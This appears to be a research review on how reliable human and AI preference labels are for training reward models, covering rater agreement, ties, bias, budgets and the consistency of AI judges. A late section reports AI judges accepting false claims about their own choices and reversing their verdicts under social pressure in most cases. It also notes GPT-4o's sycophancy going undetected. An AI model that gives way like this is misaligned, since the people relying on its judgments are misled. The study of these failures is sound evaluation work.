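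*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how agreement between raters varied with the strength of their preferences in HelpSteer3, where several people had scored that strength from 1 to 3. It set aside one rater's judgment of a pair and kept the case only if the other raters all preferred the same answer. The remaining rater agreed with them 96% of the time when their average strength was 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 cases when it was higher.

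Perfect agreement across thousands of independent judgments is hard to believe. If the dataset's makers discarded pairs on which two raters' scores differed by more than two points, only slight preferences could contradict each other. The agreement would then be an automatic result of the filtering, and weak evidence of how reliable the raters were.

Strength scores also add error, because people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, one expert gave the lowest or highest score to 10% of items, while another did so for 81%. The experts rated single items, but people may differ just as widely in what they mean by "much better" when they compare two.

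Another option is to show more answers at once. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared six interfaces in a study of 360 people, who judged text summaries and colour adjustments to images. They recommend letting people rank several options and indicate how far apart those options are. A ranking yields more information per screen, but a third answer may affect how people compare the first two.

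### Ties and "no opinion"

When Dsouza and Kovatchev let raters choose neither answer, they did so 20% of the time. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forcing a choice in such cases distorts the strength of the preferences a reward model learns. One extension of the Bradley–Terry model shows how:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A higher $\theta$ makes ties more common. At $\theta = 2$, a third of comparisons between equally good answers end in a tie. If A is 1 point better, 57.6% of raters choose A, 15.5% choose B and 26.9% see a tie. If the raters who see a tie have to choose and do so at random, 71% of labels favour A, and an ordinary fit gives an estimated gap of 0.90 instead of 1. If half of comparisons between equally good answers end in a tie, the estimated gap falls to 0.77.

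Ties seem to reflect small differences. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people score two answers out of 100 and then name a winner or a tie. When people read the answers, their two scores differed by an average of 42 points if they named a winner and 3 if they declared a tie. But they had just entered the scores, so they may have chosen a verdict to match them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties on Chatbot Arena are more common between models that win about equally often.

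*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) argues that a tie does not show that two models are equally good. It found that ties were more common on very easy and highly objective questions, and that ignoring ties improved predictions of later results by 1% to 3%. This matters more for ranking models than for training a reward model. If both answers to an easy question are correct, "equally good" is the right label, even if one model is better overall.

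A tie option can also let raters avoid close comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some experts never declared a tie, while others did so in up to 26% of comparisons. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

Survey researchers have a similar worry that a "no opinion" option lets people avoid the work of forming an answer. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, which draws on nine experiments in household surveys, found that the option appealed most to the least educated respondents, some of whom may have had opinions but chose it to avoid that work. *Scale-Sensitive Response Behavior* reports that findings on whether such options improve data remain contradictory, and lists other reasons for choosing them, including mixed feelings and not understanding the question. A rating screen could separate these reasons with different buttons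 for "equally good", "I can't judge" and "the question is unclear". That would keep out some answers that don't reflect a real preference, but the developer would probably also lose some real preferences.

### Order, criteria and time

Reversing the order of the answers for half the raters cancels position bias on average, but it can make the labels look less reliable. Broukhim and colleagues showed people answers one after the other and found that they scored the second about 2.6 points higher. Raters who see different orders are therefore biased toward different answers, and they disagree more than if they had all seen the same order. Using the same order for everyone would increase agreement but leave the bias in the labels.

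Broukhim and colleagues also had some people listen to the answers instead of reading them. Length raised scores about 40% more among readers than among listeners. But the two groups' average scores favoured the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts, so using audio to reduce length bias might change many other preferences too.

Explicit criteria should help when raters understand "helpful" differently, but they don't guarantee agreement. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes a dataset in which people scored summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Agreement between experts was only 0.41 in the first round and rose to 0.71 in the second, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts may have become more accurate, or only more alike in how they scored. A list of criteria can also add error if it leaves out something raters care about, such as kindness, because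 they may then ignore it when scoring.

More time should reduce random error. In the drift-diffusion model, when one answer is 1 point better than the other, a rater who waits for twice as much evidence chooses it 88% of the time instead of 73%. But this takes 3.3 times as long. Three hurried raters would need almost as much time in total, and their majority would be right only 82% of the time.

Extra time does not correct a bias in the evidence unless the rater uses it to look at something new, for example by checking a claim. If length makes the worse answer seem 0.3 points better, the hurried rater picks it 57% of the time and the patient one 65%. Broukhim and colleagues found that raters sped up during a session while their average scores stayed the same. They interpret this as growing efficiency, but individual judgments could have become less accurate without changing the average.

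### Training raters to answer as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get raters to choose in the way a preference model assumes they do. People compared short paths of a vehicle on a grid, where each move lost a point, a coin earned one and reaching the goal earned 50. Researchers using RLHF usually assume that people prefer the path with more points (higher "partial return"). But people may instead prefer the path with less regret, meaning the one whose moves are closer to optimal. A path that picks up a coin while driving away from the goal can earn more points but involve more regret.

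The researchers taught everyone the points first. They then trained some people to calculate one of the two quantities, and for others changed only the question. The standard question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage people to judge by regret, which reflected "better decision-making". The table compares each group with an untrained group that saw the standard question:

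| Change | Target | Labels fitted the target better | Learned reward led to better driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | No clear change | Yes |

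Each group had only nine or ten people, but the first and fourth rows still give some reason not to judge labels by how well they fit the assumed formula. In the first, better-fitting labels produced a worse reward, and in the fourth, the reward improved although the fit did not. The effects of wording were also hard to predict. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to steer people towards a third rule significantly moved their answers towards regret instead.

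The researchers told people what to value so they could check the learned reward against those values, which means the experiment can't show what training does to people's own values. A rater who learns to score answers by counting correct facts will probably become more consistent, but her labels may no longer reflect her preference for kind answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that most RLHF for language models concerns single answers, where the difference between their rules largely disappears.

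### How to spend 10,000 judgments

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 judgments, and raters make independent errors with a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If three people judge each pair, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are:

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104$$

A majority of three is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, and a majority of five 5.8%. But the developer can then afford far fewer pairs. The bound that Chowdhury and colleagues proved for training on flipped labels implies that each label is worth about $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of an error-free one:

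| Judgments per pair | Pairs | Wrong labels | Equivalent error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 10.4% | 2,090 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 5.8% | 1,560 |

By this measure, the developer does best by labeling 10,000 different pairs once each. The advantage shrinks as the flip rate approaches 50% but never disappears. However, if preparing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as one judgment, perhaps because an expert has to write the prompt, collecting three judgments per pair is a better use of money. Repeated judgments also make more sense for a test set, where wrong labels directly distort the measured accuracy. In either case, repetition doesn't correct a bias that annotators share.

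The choice of which answers to compare also affects the error. Sun and colleagues show that the share of labels that rank two answers correctly depends on $\beta$ multiplied by $\sigma$, the spread in the answers' quality. As $\beta^2\sigma^2$ rises from 2 to 10, the share rises from 73% to 84%. Comparing more varied answers can therefore improve labels as much as finding more careful raters. But if all the pairs are easy, the reward model learns little about fine distinctions.

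Broukhim and colleagues suggest using AI scores to decide where extra raters are needed. A single person's rating matched the human panel's winner 76% to 78% of the time when an AI judge gave the two answers very different scores, but only 49% to 52% of the time when the scores were close. They propose two raters for pairs with a wide score gap and three for the rest. But if people and the AI judge share a bias, the pairs it affects may get the fewest checks.

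Repeating a small subset of judgments can test the assumptions behind such a budget. The developer could reserve 1,000 of the 10,000 judgments for 250 pairs, with two people judging each pair twice, several days apart. Half the repeats would show the two answers in swapped positions. If raters repeated 68% of their choices, the true repeat rate would probably be between 64% and 72%, which implies a flip rate of 17% to 24% if it is the same for every pair. Lower agreement after a swap would point to position bias, and comparing the two raters would help show how much people's preferences differ. To detect a shared preference for length, the subset should also include pairs where the better answer is known, such as a long reply with a false claim next to a short correct one.

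### Using behaviour instead of stated preferences

A developer can also record what people do with an answer, such as whether they accept a suggested line of code, how much of a drafted email they rewrite, or whether they come back the next week. Wilson and colleagues used a similar measure when they asked whether students had hung up their posters. This way, people don't have to describe their preferences, and they are less likely to think about the effect on the AI system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed they were training a system changed their answers, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm.

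But position, length and a confident tone can influence what people do as well as what they say they prefer. Each kind of behaviour can also mislead in its own way. A programmer may accept code because it looks right and delete it an hour later, so it is better to check whether the code is still there the next day. Someone may heavily rewrite a good draft because the letter matters to her, yet abandon a useless one without changing a word, so counting only edits would rate the useless draft above the good one.

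Continued use is even harder to interpret. Suppose a clear reply settles the question for 80% of users and a vague one for 40%, and everyone else sends another message. A developer who counts another message as satisfaction will record 60% satisfaction for the vague reply and 20% for the clear one. People may also return out of habit, or because the system flatters them. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update measured usage but did not reveal the model's sycophancy.

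Behaviour is perhaps most useful as a check on labels. If raters prefer longer emails but users keep deleting the extra sentences, the deletions give the developer a reason to suspect length bias, which the labels alone could not do.

### AI judges under false attribution and pressure

Wu tested whether AI judges would notice being told they had made the opposite choice. Fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, each compared 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explained their choices. Wu then calmly thanked the model for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

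Wu's human participants missed 91% of swaps, but comparing them with the models is unfair to them. The models still had both answers and their own earlier choice in the conversation, while the people had to rely on memory.

In another version, the models first gave only their choice, without reasoning. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, which suggests that it had been detecting the mismatch from its earlier explanation. Six models almost always caught the false attribution with or without their reasoning, and one did better without it. The surge "from near-zero to over 50%" described in the abstract is therefore not typical.

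Social pressure had a much larger effect. In this test, the message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. A coding error invalidated the results for two of the fifteen models. Among the other thirteen, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. The similarity to the 91% for people is a coincidence, since Wu did not put people under the same pressure.

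The message always favoured the answer the model had rejected, whatever its merits. It is sometimes reasonable for a judge to change its verdict, especially on a close pair, but a judge that nearly always does so adds little to the opinion of the person it is talking to. Neither result shows how many labels an AI judge gets wrong in ordinary use, where it sees each pair once and nobody argues with it. The pressure result matters more when judges debate or see each other's verdicts.

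### How consistent AI judges are

AI judges can also contradict themselves without any pressure. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each of three models three times with identical instructions. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which the judge picks a winner or declares a tie, the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases, so any two of its runs agreed at most 74% of the time on average. This is not obviously better than the 68% for people in the memory study, though the two tests used different material.

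Turning off the randomness in an AI judge's output makes it give the same answer each time, but doesn't make it more accurate. On a test of whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, Qwen3-32B averaged 79.4% with randomness and scored 79.2% without it. Taking the majority answer from three runs gave 80.6%. If the model's errors had been independent, the majority would have reached about 89%, so it was mostly making the same mistakes each time.

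An AI judge's scores can also depend on the grading scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Each model's scores were fairly consistent across scales for tasks such as detecting toxic language, but much less so for open-ended answers. The models agreed best with people on the 0-to-5 scale. The same paper cites a 2025 finding that leading judges were inconsistent in their preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may be more consistent.

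Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with each other more than people did, and suggested that this may reflect a shared bias.

Researchers also usually validate AI judges against human labels, so errors in those labels affect which judge looks best. Suppose a bias towards length makes the human majority choose the wrong answer on 20% of test pairs. A judge that is always right will agree with the labels 80% of the time, while one that shares the humans' bias exactly will agree 100% of the time. A developer who picks the judge with the highest agreement will choose the biased one. On factual questions, the developer could catch the mistake by looking up the answers, but on other questions the only check may be more human judgments.
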